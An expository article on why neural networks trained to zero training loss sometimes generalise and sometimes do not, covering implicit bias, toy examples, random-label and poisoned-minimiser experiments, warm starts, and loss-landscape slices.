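# Training-loss minimisers that do and do not generalise: basins, barriers and implicit bias

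## How one training set can have many perfect fits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the correct answers for a set of examples, the training set. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers, averaged over the examples; a common choice is the squared difference. A minimiser is a setting of the weights at which the training loss is as low as it can go, or negligibly above that. But people want a network to give good outputs on inputs outside the training set. To estimate how well it does this, they hold back some examples from the same source and average the loss over those, which gives the validation loss, also called the test loss. A minimiser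 generalises if its validation loss is also low.

The standard training method is gradient descent, which starts from some setting of the weights, usually small random numbers. The gradient of the training loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Computing the gradient over a large training set at every step is slow, so practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples at a time. Neither version uses the validation loss.

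A model is overparameterised when it has more weights than it has numbers to fit. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) writes this condition as D > qN, for D weights, N training examples and q outputs per example. Such a model can typically fit its training data with many different weight settings. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that some of these settings generalise well while others do not. Where training ends up depends on the starting weights and on choices such as the step size, as *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes. The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to end at some minimisers rather than others when no term in the loss favours them. Some writers use the phrase only for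 a tendency towards minimisers that generalise. The neutral sense is safer, because the same tendency can help with one source of data and hurt with another.

### Fitting random labels

Statistical learning theory, the classical account of why training works, guarantees that performance on the training data is a good guide to performance on new data if the functions a method can return are limited enough in their flexibility. Large networks look far too flexible to meet this condition. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) spells out a reply that defenders of the classical account had, which is that perhaps SGD only ever reaches a small and inflexible part of what the network could express.

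In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard image networks on it without changing any settings. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set, without weight decay (an explicit pull of the weights towards zero) or random cropping of the images. Adding both raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a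 thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

So SGD can reach settings that amount to pure memorisation, and explicit regularisation accounts for a few points of test accuracy out of more than eighty. But a network that fits random labels does not minimise the loss on the true labels, so the experiment does not show that the true labels have bad minimisers too. A theorem from the same paper does show this: a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. To prove it, one projects the inputs onto a line so that they become n distinct numbers. One then gives the network n hidden units, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly after it, and puts one threshold just before each number. Each input along the line switches on exactly one more unit than the input before it, so one can set the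 output weights one at a time to hit every target.

The theorem holds for any labels, including a mixture of right and wrong ones. One can apply it to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their true labels and the 10,000 test images with false labels. At the size that Zhang and colleagues used, each image has 2,352 numbers, so about 122,000 weights are enough for a network that is perfect on the training set and wrong on every test image, provided no two images are identical. Bad minimisers therefore exist, but ordinary training does not end at them. Flexibility could not explain this, so the open question became how training reaches one minimiser rather than another.

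### A line of solutions with no barrier

Two weights and one training example are enough to produce many perfect fits. Suppose the model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the example has input (1, 1) and target 2. The training loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)², which is zero wherever w1 + w2 = 2. The weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) are therefore all minimisers, as is every other point on that line. But for the input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 1, 2 and 5 respectively.

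The loss stays at zero along the line between any two of these solutions. The barrier between two solutions is how far the loss along a path between them rises above the linear interpolation of their own losses, so here it is zero.

Gradient descent from a given starting point nonetheless ends at one particular point. The gradient is 2(w1 + w2 − 2) for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and w1 − w2 stays constant. From (0, 0) with step size 0.1, the weights go to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), then (0.784, 0.784), approaching (1, 1). A run from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), with the same loss.

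Zhang and colleagues gave the general version for linear models. Every SGD step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so a run that starts from zero can only reach combinations of the training inputs. If none of the training inputs is redundant, exactly one such combination fits the data, and it is also the minimiser with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). In the example, (1, 1) has norm 1.41 and (2, 0) has norm 2. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) treats this as a trivial fact about linear regression. It is trivial, but it illustrates implicit bias, because SGD finds the smallest-norm minimiser even though the loss has no term for the norm. The corresponding theorems for networks are harder to prove and depend on more assumptions.

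In this example, the loss surface has the same curvature (matrix of second derivatives) at every minimiser, zero along the line and 4 across it, so its shape does not distinguish one minimiser from another. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, noticed the same thing for models of this general kind and concluded that an optimiser cannot find the better minimisers without an explicit penalty. That seems too strong, because the starting point determines which minimiser gradient descent reaches here, and starting at zero works as well as a penalty on the norm. Whether that minimiser is a better one depends on the true rule. Gradient descent from zero finds the rule if it is x1 + x2, but if it is 2·x1, the right weights are (2, 0) and the learned weights give a squared error of 1 on the input (1, 0).

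### Separate solutions with a barrier

Wu and colleagues expected networks to behave differently, because a network's loss surface can hold good and bad solutions in separate valleys rather than forming a single bowl or trough. But separate valleys can look the same, as a model with one weight shows.

Suppose a model predicts sin(w·x) and is trained on the inputs 1 and 2, with targets generated by w = 1 (sin 1 ≈ 0.84 and sin 2 ≈ 0.91). Adding 2π to w adds a whole number of full turns to the angle w·x at both inputs, so w = 1 + 2πk fits both examples exactly for every whole number k. These solutions can give different predictions at inputs that aren't whole numbers. At x = 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.479 and w = 1 + 2π gives −0.479. If w = 1 is the true weight, the second prediction has a squared error of 0.92.

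The table follows the mean squared training loss from w = 1 to w = 1 + 2π ≈ 7.28.

| Fraction of the way | w | Output at x = 1 (target 0.84) | Output at x = 2 (target 0.91) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 1.79 | 0.98 | −0.42 | 0.89 |
| 1/4 | 2.57 | 0.54 | −0.91 | 1.70 |
| 3/8 | 3.36 | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 1/2 | 4.14 | −0.84 | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| 5/8 | 4.93 | −0.98 | −0.42 | 2.53 |
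| 0.69 | 5.36 | −0.80 | −0.96 | 3.09 |
| 3/4 | 5.71 | −0.54 | −0.91 | 2.61 |
| 7/8 | 6.50 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 7.28 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0 |

Both ends have zero loss, so the barrier height is the loss at the peak, about 3.09. With a single weight, every path between them crosses that peak. The dip near w = 3.33 is a local minimum, so no small change of w lowers the loss there, but the loss is still 0.68, which is far from a fit.

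This model has one weight and two targets, so it is not overparameterised by the count of weights against examples. But that count is only a rough guide. Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate this with the same family of sine curves, which has a single parameter but infinite capacity, in the technical sense of how many points it can label in every possible way. The exact repetition in the example depends on the inputs being whole numbers. For other inputs, the distant solutions generally fit only approximately, though there are always some that fit as closely as one likes.

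The second derivative of the training loss is cos²1 + 4cos²2 ≈ 0.98 at every solution. The whole loss curve repeats every 2π, so any measure of flatness or width that uses only the training loss and distances in w is the same for all of them. The solutions differ in the value of w, which is 1 for one solution, 7.28 for the next one up and −5.28 for the next one down.

A rule that favours small weights would therefore choose w = 1, and gradient descent from w = 0 with small steps also ends there. This is correct if the data came from w = 1. If they came from w = 1 + 2π, the two training examples would be the same as before, so both methods would still give w = 1, which would now be wrong, with a squared error of 0.92 at x = 0.5. Which solution has the smaller weight also depends on how the model is written. If we write the same model as sin((u + 2π)·x), with u as the weight, the solution at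 w = 1 + 2π becomes u = 1 and the one at w = 1 becomes u = −5.28. The rule then chooses the other solution, although the set of available functions is the same.

A selection rule helps only as far as it suits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this point to criticise explanations of deep learning that appeal to a preference for simple solutions. They argue that low norm, smoothness and short description all depend on how one writes the model down, and that calling such a property simplicity hides a substantive assumption about the data. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, reach a compatible result by calculation, finding that the bias that generalises best in their setting depends on how the true parameters are distributed. An early experiment by Zhang and colleagues hints at the same conclusion. They fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly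 with a kernel model (a linear model on transformed inputs), and the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 and halved the error. The two norms belong to different representations, so the result doesn't refute small norm as a tie-breaker within one representation, but it does show that the size of the norm alone predicts little about test error.

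### Three meanings of "basin"

Much of the argument about minimisers concerns the low region around each one, its basin, and researchers use that word for different things.

One definition of a basin is the set of points around the minimiser where the loss stays below a chosen cutoff. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) used the word this way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, objected that "around" was vague, and defined the basin as the points one can reach from the minimiser in a straight line without crossing the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1, the basin of w = 1 in the sine example runs from 0.43 to 1.32.

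A minimiser's basin of attraction, a concept Wu and colleagues borrowed from the study of dynamical systems, is the set of starting points from which training reaches that minimiser. With very small steps, the basin for w = 1 runs from −0.92 to 2.37 and is more than three times as wide. Training that starts between 2.37 and 5.36 ends in the dip at 3.33 and never fits the data.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use "basin" for a linearly connected set of solutions. The barrier on the straight line between two settings A and B is the largest value, over all mixing shares α from 0 to 1, of

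L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)].

Their definition extends this from pairs to mixtures of any number of points, and requires the excess to be at most a small tolerance. Under this definition, w = 1 and w = 7.28 lie in different basins unless the tolerance is at least 3.09.

In the two-weight example, the three definitions of a basin give very different regions around (1, 1). The cutoff basin is an endless strip with infinite area. The basin of attraction is the line w1 = w2, which has no area. The linearly connected basin is the whole plane. The claim that good solutions have bigger basins could therefore be true under one definition and false under another, and evidence for it under one definition is not necessarily evidence for it under another.

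### Poisoned solutions and ordinary overfitting

A poisoned solution is a minimiser that someone has made to generalise badly by training on the real examples together with extra ones that have wrong answers. In the sine model, suppose the truth is w = 1 and we add the false example x = 0.5 with target −0.479. The solution w = 1 no longer fits, but w = 1 + 2π still does. Any solution with zero loss on all three points is now wrong at 0.5.

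Ordinary overfitting can happen even when every training label is correct. Suppose the true value is w = 1 + 2π and the training set has only the inputs 1 and 2. A normal run from w = 0 ends at w = 1, which also fits both examples perfectly. The same third example, x = 0.5 with target −0.479, is now correct, and adding it fixes the overfitting because w = 1 doesn't fit it.

The two kinds of failure look alike from the training loss in the toy model, but not in real networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained a small network on 0.1% of MNIST, about 60 images, and it reached 67.5% test accuracy, against 97.7% with the full training set. On the loss surface of a small training set, the solutions from these small-data runs were large and flat. Poisoned solutions were markedly smaller than normally trained ones, even when the wrongly labelled images made up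 only about 3% of the original training set. An account of why training avoids poisoned solutions may therefore explain little about why it overfits when data are scarce. Juneja and colleagues similarly cautioned that researchers obtain the very sharp, memorising minimisers only by training against the test set, and that it is less clear whether width separates good from bad among networks trained in the usual way.

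## Experiments that build bad minimisers on purpose

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that a large enough network has minimisers that get every test image wrong, but its proof uses a specially built two-layer network. To find such minimisers in the networks people use, researchers have made poisoned solutions. These can show that bad minimisers exist, but not whether training on the ordinary loss can end at one. Other experiments test this by keeping the ordinary loss and changing only the starting weights.

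### Rewarding wrong answers on extra data

Wu and colleagues prepared an attack set, a collection of extra examples that all carry wrong labels, and minimised

R_train(θ) + γ·R_attack(θ).

Here θ is the weights, R_train is the average loss on the training set, R_attack is the average loss on the attack set against the wrong labels, and γ sets how much the attack loss counts. Neither term can be negative, so a small sum means the training loss is also small. The weights then minimise the ordinary training loss, but training on the wrong labels has made the network less accurate on the test set. Varying γ and the size of the attack set gave a series of minimisers, some no better than guessing on the test set.

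The attack sets could be much larger than the training sets. In one experiment, the training set was the first 512 MNIST images, and the remaining tens of thousands were available for the attack. Another experiment used a ResNet, an image network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. The network had about half a million weights and was trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the other 40,000 as the attack set.

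*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* used a similar method, which it called poisoning. Its ordinary loss was the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The poisoned loss is

(1 − β)·(average of −log p over the training set) + β·(average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set).

The second term is smallest when p is close to zero on the poison examples, so any wrong answer is enough, whereas an attack set specifies a particular one. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each batch.

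On the swiss roll, a toy problem with two classes of points in spirals, ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy. The experimenters took the weights from every tenth epoch (pass through the training set) of that run and started poisoned training from each. Every time, they found a minimiser with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. They say these minimisers lie close to every point on SGD's path. Part of their evidence is a two-dimensional map made with a method that distorts distances, so it is hard to tell how close the minimisers are.

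They also trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training gave 28.2%, both with 100% training accuracy. The two runs had the same architecture, initial weights and settings apart from β.

Training with a poison set still proves that bad minimisers exist, because the ordinary training loss at the final weights, computed without the poison set, is close to zero. But the poisoned run followed the gradient of a different loss, so it isn't evidence that training on the real examples alone would reach such a minimiser. It also doesn't show how common bad minimisers are. The small-data runs of Fan and colleagues suggest that poisoned solutions aren't typical of bad minimisers in flatness and size.

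Ordinary training can trivially end at a poisoned solution by starting there. With squared loss, each example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so SGD does not move, whichever examples it samples. A more informative test is whether training reaches a bad minimiser from a starting point chosen without searching for such a minimiser.

### Fitting random labels first

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, constructed such a start from the training images alone, without their labels. The procedure has four steps:

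1. Make R copies of every training image, and set a random N% of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give every copy a label drawn uniformly at random.
3. Train the network from ordinary random weights until it fits all of these labels.
4. Use the resulting weights as the start for a second round of training, on the original images with their true labels.

The last step minimises the ordinary training loss with correct labels. With plain SGD, ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both kinds of start, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% when it had first been trained on random labels. Liu and colleagues repeated this with four architectures on four image datasets. Test accuracy dropped by up to 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, and the drop was smaller for DenseNet. Raising R increased the drop, quickly at first and then more slowly.

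In a toy version, the training data are two well-separated clouds of 50 points each. Starting from random weights, SGD puts the boundary between the classes roughly midway between the clouds. If the model is first trained on random labels, the boundary winds among the points, and training on the true labels then changes it only until every point is on the right side.

The distances the weights travelled are consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from earlier weights W1 to later weights W2 as ‖W1 − W2‖ / ‖W2‖. From a random start, plain SGD travelled about 0.9, whether the labels were true or random. From the random-label solution, it typically travelled only about 0.2 to fit the true labels. DenseNet, whose test accuracy suffered least, travelled further, between 0.35 and 0.54. So plain SGD seems to stop at the first adequate fit it reaches, and its bias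 towards better solutions is too weak to undo a bad start.

Plain SGD here means SGD without data augmentation, an L2 penalty or momentum. Data augmentation trains on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Momentum makes each step include a decaying sum of earlier steps. With all three, ResNet-18 reached about 95.3% test accuracy from both starts. Liu and colleagues also tested every combination of the three, and the table gives the mean test accuracy over five runs.

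| Additions to plain SGD | From random weights | After random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

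Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation matters far more than people had thought, because it penalises complicated models even far from any minimiser and so helps SGD find simple ones. The momentum row does not fit this explanation well, because momentum alone nearly closes the gap without penalising complicated models. With their coefficient of 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to a step ten times as long as in plain SGD, so longer steps could explain the escape.

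The distances under the full recipe are also hard to interpret, because the measure divides by the norm of the final weights, which the L2 penalty makes small. Weights that only shrank to a tenth of their starting size would score 9. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 travelled 3.9 from random weights and 12.4 from the random-label solution. Liu and colleagues took this as a hint that the additions had changed the landscape around the bad start.

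### Objections and a reproduction

Two referees who reviewed *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020) for NeurIPS commented on the learning rate (the step size η), which is low when training on random labels ends and high again when training on true labels begins. One suspected that a large enough rate could move the network out of the bad minimum without any regulariser, and objected that results for a single choice of settings could not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of regularisation. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an unusually large rate might let plain SGD escape, but they had kept to standard schedules to isolate the effect of regularisation.

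The submitted title stated that explicit regularisation is stronger than implicit bias. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) recommended "can be stronger" instead, and noted that regularisation may trade off against the learning rate in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network to a standard range.

Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in a report with the same title, rewrote the experiment in a different software library and ran ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. They found the same loss of test accuracy after training on random labels and the same recovery with the full recipe. They lacked the computing time to test the additions one by one, so their reproduction supports the main effect but does not test the middle rows of the table. They could not reproduce some of the weight-norm measurements. They also found that the original code blanks one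 colour channel of a chosen pixel instead of the whole pixel.

Coelho and colleagues also questioned the word "global", since 100% training accuracy doesn't establish that the loss is as low as it can go. The point is fair for cross-entropy, because scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies everything correctly can often lower the loss further. Earlier work, which one of the NeurIPS referees pointed out, had partly dealt with this. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) trained a five-layer network for 30 epochs with some share of the CIFAR-10 labels shuffled, then for 80 epochs with the correct labels. They compared networks with no training errors at matched training losses, close to 0.006. The more labels they had shuffled, the worse the test accuracy, and larger initial weights had a similar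 effect.

Liao and colleagues then removed the effect of scale by dividing each layer's weights by their norm, which leaves every classification unchanged in the networks they studied. The training losses were no longer equal, and the networks with higher normalised training loss also had higher normalised test loss.

### Warm starts

When new data arrive, people often continue training from the existing weights. This is called a warm start, and it is milder than fitting random labels. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all of it from random weights. Both halves came from the same source and had correct labels.

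With SGD on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached a validation accuracy of 56.2% from a fresh start and 51.7% from a warm start. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step for each weight, it reached 78.0% and 74.4%. The accuracies are low because these experiments used a small fixed learning rate and no augmentation. The warm start did not reduce training accuracy. A few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to lower validation accuracy, and a smaller first portion lowered it further. Logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss surface has no separate valleys, lost less than a percentage point.

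Here the L2 penalty did not close the gap. At the strongest setting that Ash and Adams report, fresh starts averaged 72.7% and warm starts 63.9%, with a wide spread between runs. This conflicts with the simple reading of the random-label experiment, that regularisation repairs a bad start. But Ash and Adams used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate that Liu and colleagues used. When Ash and Adams searched over learning rates and batch sizes, they found warm-started networks that generalised as well as fresh ones. These took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so training had in effect discarded the warm start.

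Ash and Adams got better results with less computation by multiplying all the old weights by a number such as 0.6 and adding a little random noise, a method they called shrink and perturb. It matched the accuracy of a fresh start and took less time. Shrinking the weights changes none of the classifications in a network with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) and no bias terms or batch normalisation. The harm therefore cannot come entirely from what the network has learned to answer, and the scale of the weights must matter too. Ash and Adams also found that new examples produced much larger gradients than old ones after a warm start, and that shrinking the weights evened out the gradients.

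*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) connects warm starts with random labels by varying the size of the first dataset and the share of wrong labels in it. Smaller first datasets and more wrong labels both lowered final test accuracy, although the networks ended with near-perfect training accuracy.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested the referees' suspicion about the learning rate more directly by training ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the whole training set for 160 epochs. The standard schedule cut the learning rate by 3% every epoch, so it fell from 0.1 to about 0.0014 after 140 epochs. Networks that switched to the full dataset at that rate stayed behind fresh ones. Resetting the rate to 0.1 at the switch removed the gap entirely, and smaller resets helped less. All these runs used the same weight decay, so a difference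 in regularisation cannot explain the recovery, though the recovery may still have needed some weight decay.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, give a reason why the two remedies are hard to tell apart. If scaling all of a network's weights by the same factor doesn't change its outputs, as is roughly true with batch normalisation, the effect of a training step depends on its size relative to the weights. For gradient descent, the effective learning rate is then η/‖θ‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, so halving the norm has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights, so it also raises the effective learning rate.

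Lyle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images for 70 epochs and then on all of them for another 70. When they kept the norm of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second round, the final test accuracy was the same for all three. Raising the rate without controlling the norm worked less well. They describe the larger steps as giving the optimiser a chance to jump out of its current basin. Here "basin" means a basin of attraction, which depends on the step size because a valley that traps short steps may not trap long ones.

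The same idea may help reconcile the results for the L2 penalty. At each step, the penalty shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. That fraction is 5 in 100,000 at the initial settings of Liu and colleagues, but 1 in a million when the learning rate and penalty strength are both 0.001. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ash and Adams also saw a gap with a penalty a hundred times stronger. Architecture also matters. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that an L2 penalty generally made small warm-started networks more accurate than those trained from a fresh start, but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16, where shrink and perturb did well.

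Researchers now usually treat warm starts as part of a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning from new data. Lyle and colleagues distinguish a network that can no longer fit new data from one that fits them but generalises badly. Only the second has reached a bad minimiser. *FIRE* (2026) treats loss of plasticity as damaging both the ability to fit new data and the ability to generalise. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger GPT-type models could train on more text before plasticity declined, but that the amount of text grew less than proportionally with model size. Plasticity also declined during long training on an unchanging mixture of languages, which suggests that the problem doesn't require a switch of datasets. This is less direct evidence about minimisers than a comparison of two perfect fits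 to the same data.

Training on different data first is not always harmful. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks lost less plasticity when tasks changed gradually than when they changed abruptly. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports that repeating a small dataset first can speed up later learning, and proves that a two-stage procedure converges even when the first stage uses random labels. In that theorem, the second stage trains on the whole population of possible examples, so a network cannot reach a solution by memorising a finite training set. Liu and colleagues' second stage used a fixed training set, which a network can fit without learning the general rule.

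### Whether the landscape or regularisation does the selecting

Wu and colleagues argue that training finds good minimisers because of the loss landscape itself. The basins of attraction of good minimisers, they say, fill nearly all of the region where training starts. To rule out the randomness of SGD as the cause, they trained three small networks on 10,000 MNIST images, both with the full gradient and with random batches of 128. Switching from the full gradient to random batches raised test accuracy from 97.75% to 98.52% in the first network, from 97.85% to 97.87% in the second and from 96.89% to 98.41% in the third. These gains are tiny compared with the gap between these accuracies and the 10% or so that guessing among ten digits would give.

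*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* extends the comparison to thirteen optimisers, two of which do not follow the gradient. With every optimiser, an image network trained on CIFAR-10 reached a far better test accuracy than a linear model given the pixel values and their pairwise products, so the choice of optimiser is unlikely to be the main cause of good generalisation. SGD fitted both the linear model and a ResNet perfectly to the training set, but the linear model, with 298,369 weights, reached 49% test accuracy, while the ResNet, with 269,722, reached 92%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss landscape, because the two models also differ in the functions they can represent.

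The argument is weaker on starting weights. Wu and colleagues drew them from four random distributions, without regularisation, and ResNet-18 reached between 79.1% and 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They inferred that bad basins have almost no volume. But the share of successful runs equals the good basins' share of the volume only if the starting points are spread evenly over the space, and in practice they lie close to zero. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that bad basins are small near zero.

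In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained two-layer networks with sine units on true labels, using the ordinary loss and no pretraining. As they increased the scale of the first layer's initial weights, test accuracy fell to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. Large weights make a sine unit oscillate quickly, so even similar images produce nearly unrelated signals in the hidden layer. A training step that improves the output for one image then barely helps with the others, and the network has to fit each image separately. Test accuracy fell less with ReLU units. Random initial weights therefore do not guarantee a good minimiser, and their scale has to suit the network.

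The random-label experiment is compatible with the landscape account in this restricted form, since it starts training from a point that ordinary initialisation would not produce. It doesn't establish that explicit regularisation keeps ordinary training away from bad minimisers. Plain SGD from random weights already reached 84.8%, and the three additions together raised that by 10.5 points, whereas the bad start had lowered it by 28.8 points. Regularisation matters much more for recovering from a bad start, but longer steps can produce much of the same recovery.

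SGD can also leave a bad minimiser if fresh random noise is added to the labels at every step. Ordinary SGD would stay there, but label noise doesn't vanish at a perfect fit. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) analysed this method in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. Under their assumptions, training approaches a point where the gradient of the training loss plus a sharpness penalty is close to zero. The strength of the penalty is ησ²/B, where η is the learning rate, σ is the size of the noise and B is the batch size. The penalty is a form of implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss, but it affects training much as an explicit regulariser would.

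## What low-dimensional slices show

Test accuracy separates good minimisers from bad ones, but it doesn't show how they are arranged in weight space. The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all weight settings. Even a small image network has hundreds of thousands of weights, so nobody can draw the whole surface. Instead, researchers choose a line or plane through weight space, compute the loss at many points on it, and plot this slice as a curve or contour map. Every point on a slice is a real network with a real loss, but how the slice looks depends heavily on which line or plane they choose.

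### How to make a slice

The simplest slice is the line between two solutions A and B. One sets the weights to (1 − α)A + αB for several values of α between 0 and 1 and computes the loss at each one.

Three solutions w1, w2 and w3 determine a plane, unless they all lie on one line. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, draw it as follows:

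1. Take the differences u = w2 − w1 and d = w3 − w1.
2. Subtract from d the part that points along u, which leaves v = d − (⟨d, u⟩/‖u‖²)·u. Here ⟨d, u⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. Divide u and v by their own lengths. This gives two directions, û and v̂, that have length 1 and are at right angles.
4. For every point (x, y) on a grid, set the weights to w1 + x·û + y·v̂ and compute the loss.

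To compare training and validation loss, one computes both at every grid point. For example, a model with three weights might have the solutions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The recipe puts them at (0, 0), (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 1.22), an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.41, the same as their distance in weight space. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) leaves out the third step. One unit on the plot would then represent a weight-space distance of 1.41 horizontally and 1.22 vertically, so the same plane would look slightly stretched.

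A third kind of slice needs only one solution, θ*. One draws two random directions, δ and η, and plots L(θ* + αδ + βη) for a range of α and β. The difficulty is scale. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any output, but a random step of fixed length now barely affects the first layer and badly disrupts the second. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, dealt with this by filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that produces one unit or one channel of a layer. For each filter, they rescale the random entries so that their norm equals the norm of the network's own weights in that filter:

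d_ij ← (d_ij/‖d_ij‖)·‖θ_ij‖,

where d_ij is the part of the random direction that belongs to filter j of layer i. A step of size 1 then changes every filter by as much as the filter's own size.

For networks with batch normalisation, the picture can also depend on how one treats the layers' stored statistics. After training, these layers rescale their signals with a stored mean and variance, collected while the network had its final weights. These values no longer fit at other points of the slice, and this alone can make the loss look high. Izmailov and colleagues therefore recompute the statistics with one extra pass over the data when they average several networks. Li and colleagues instead interpolated the stored values along with the weights when they drew lines between solutions, and held the batch-normalisation parameters fixed on random planes.

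### Three MNIST models on one plane

Fan and colleagues mapped the training loss over a plane containing three trained models, computing the loss on different amounts of data. Model A was trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, model B on 10% of them and model C on 1%. All three look like viable minima when the loss is computed on the 1% used to train C, but only A does when it is computed on all the images. Yet training on that 1% never produced a model like A or B.

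The weights of the three models are the same in both maps, and only the images in the average differ. The full training loss is

L_all = 0.01·L_600 + 0.99·L_rest,

where L_600 is the average loss over C's 600 images and L_rest is the average over the other 59,400. C never saw those other images, and they come from the same source, so for C the second term is a validation loss. The full-data map is thus almost a map of validation loss for anyone who has only the 600 images. It shows that C is a minimum of its own training loss but not of its validation loss, and that nothing about the height of the training loss separates C from A. The sine model behaved in the same way when it got a third example.

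Model A, however, trained on every image in the full-data average, so its low loss there shows only that it fits those images. Its high accuracy on the separate MNIST test images is the evidence that it generalises.

Poisoning shows that training avoids minimisers much worse than the one it finds. This figure shows that training on a small dataset also misses much better ones, since A fits C's 600 images and is a much better model than C.

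It is harder to tell from a plane why training misses the other two minima. Fan and colleagues attribute this to C's much larger basin volume, but they measured volume separately, by moving in random directions through the full weight space. Their main MNIST network had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and about 235,000 weights, and the figure covers two of those dimensions. Any three points lie in a plane, so it is not a finding that these three models do.

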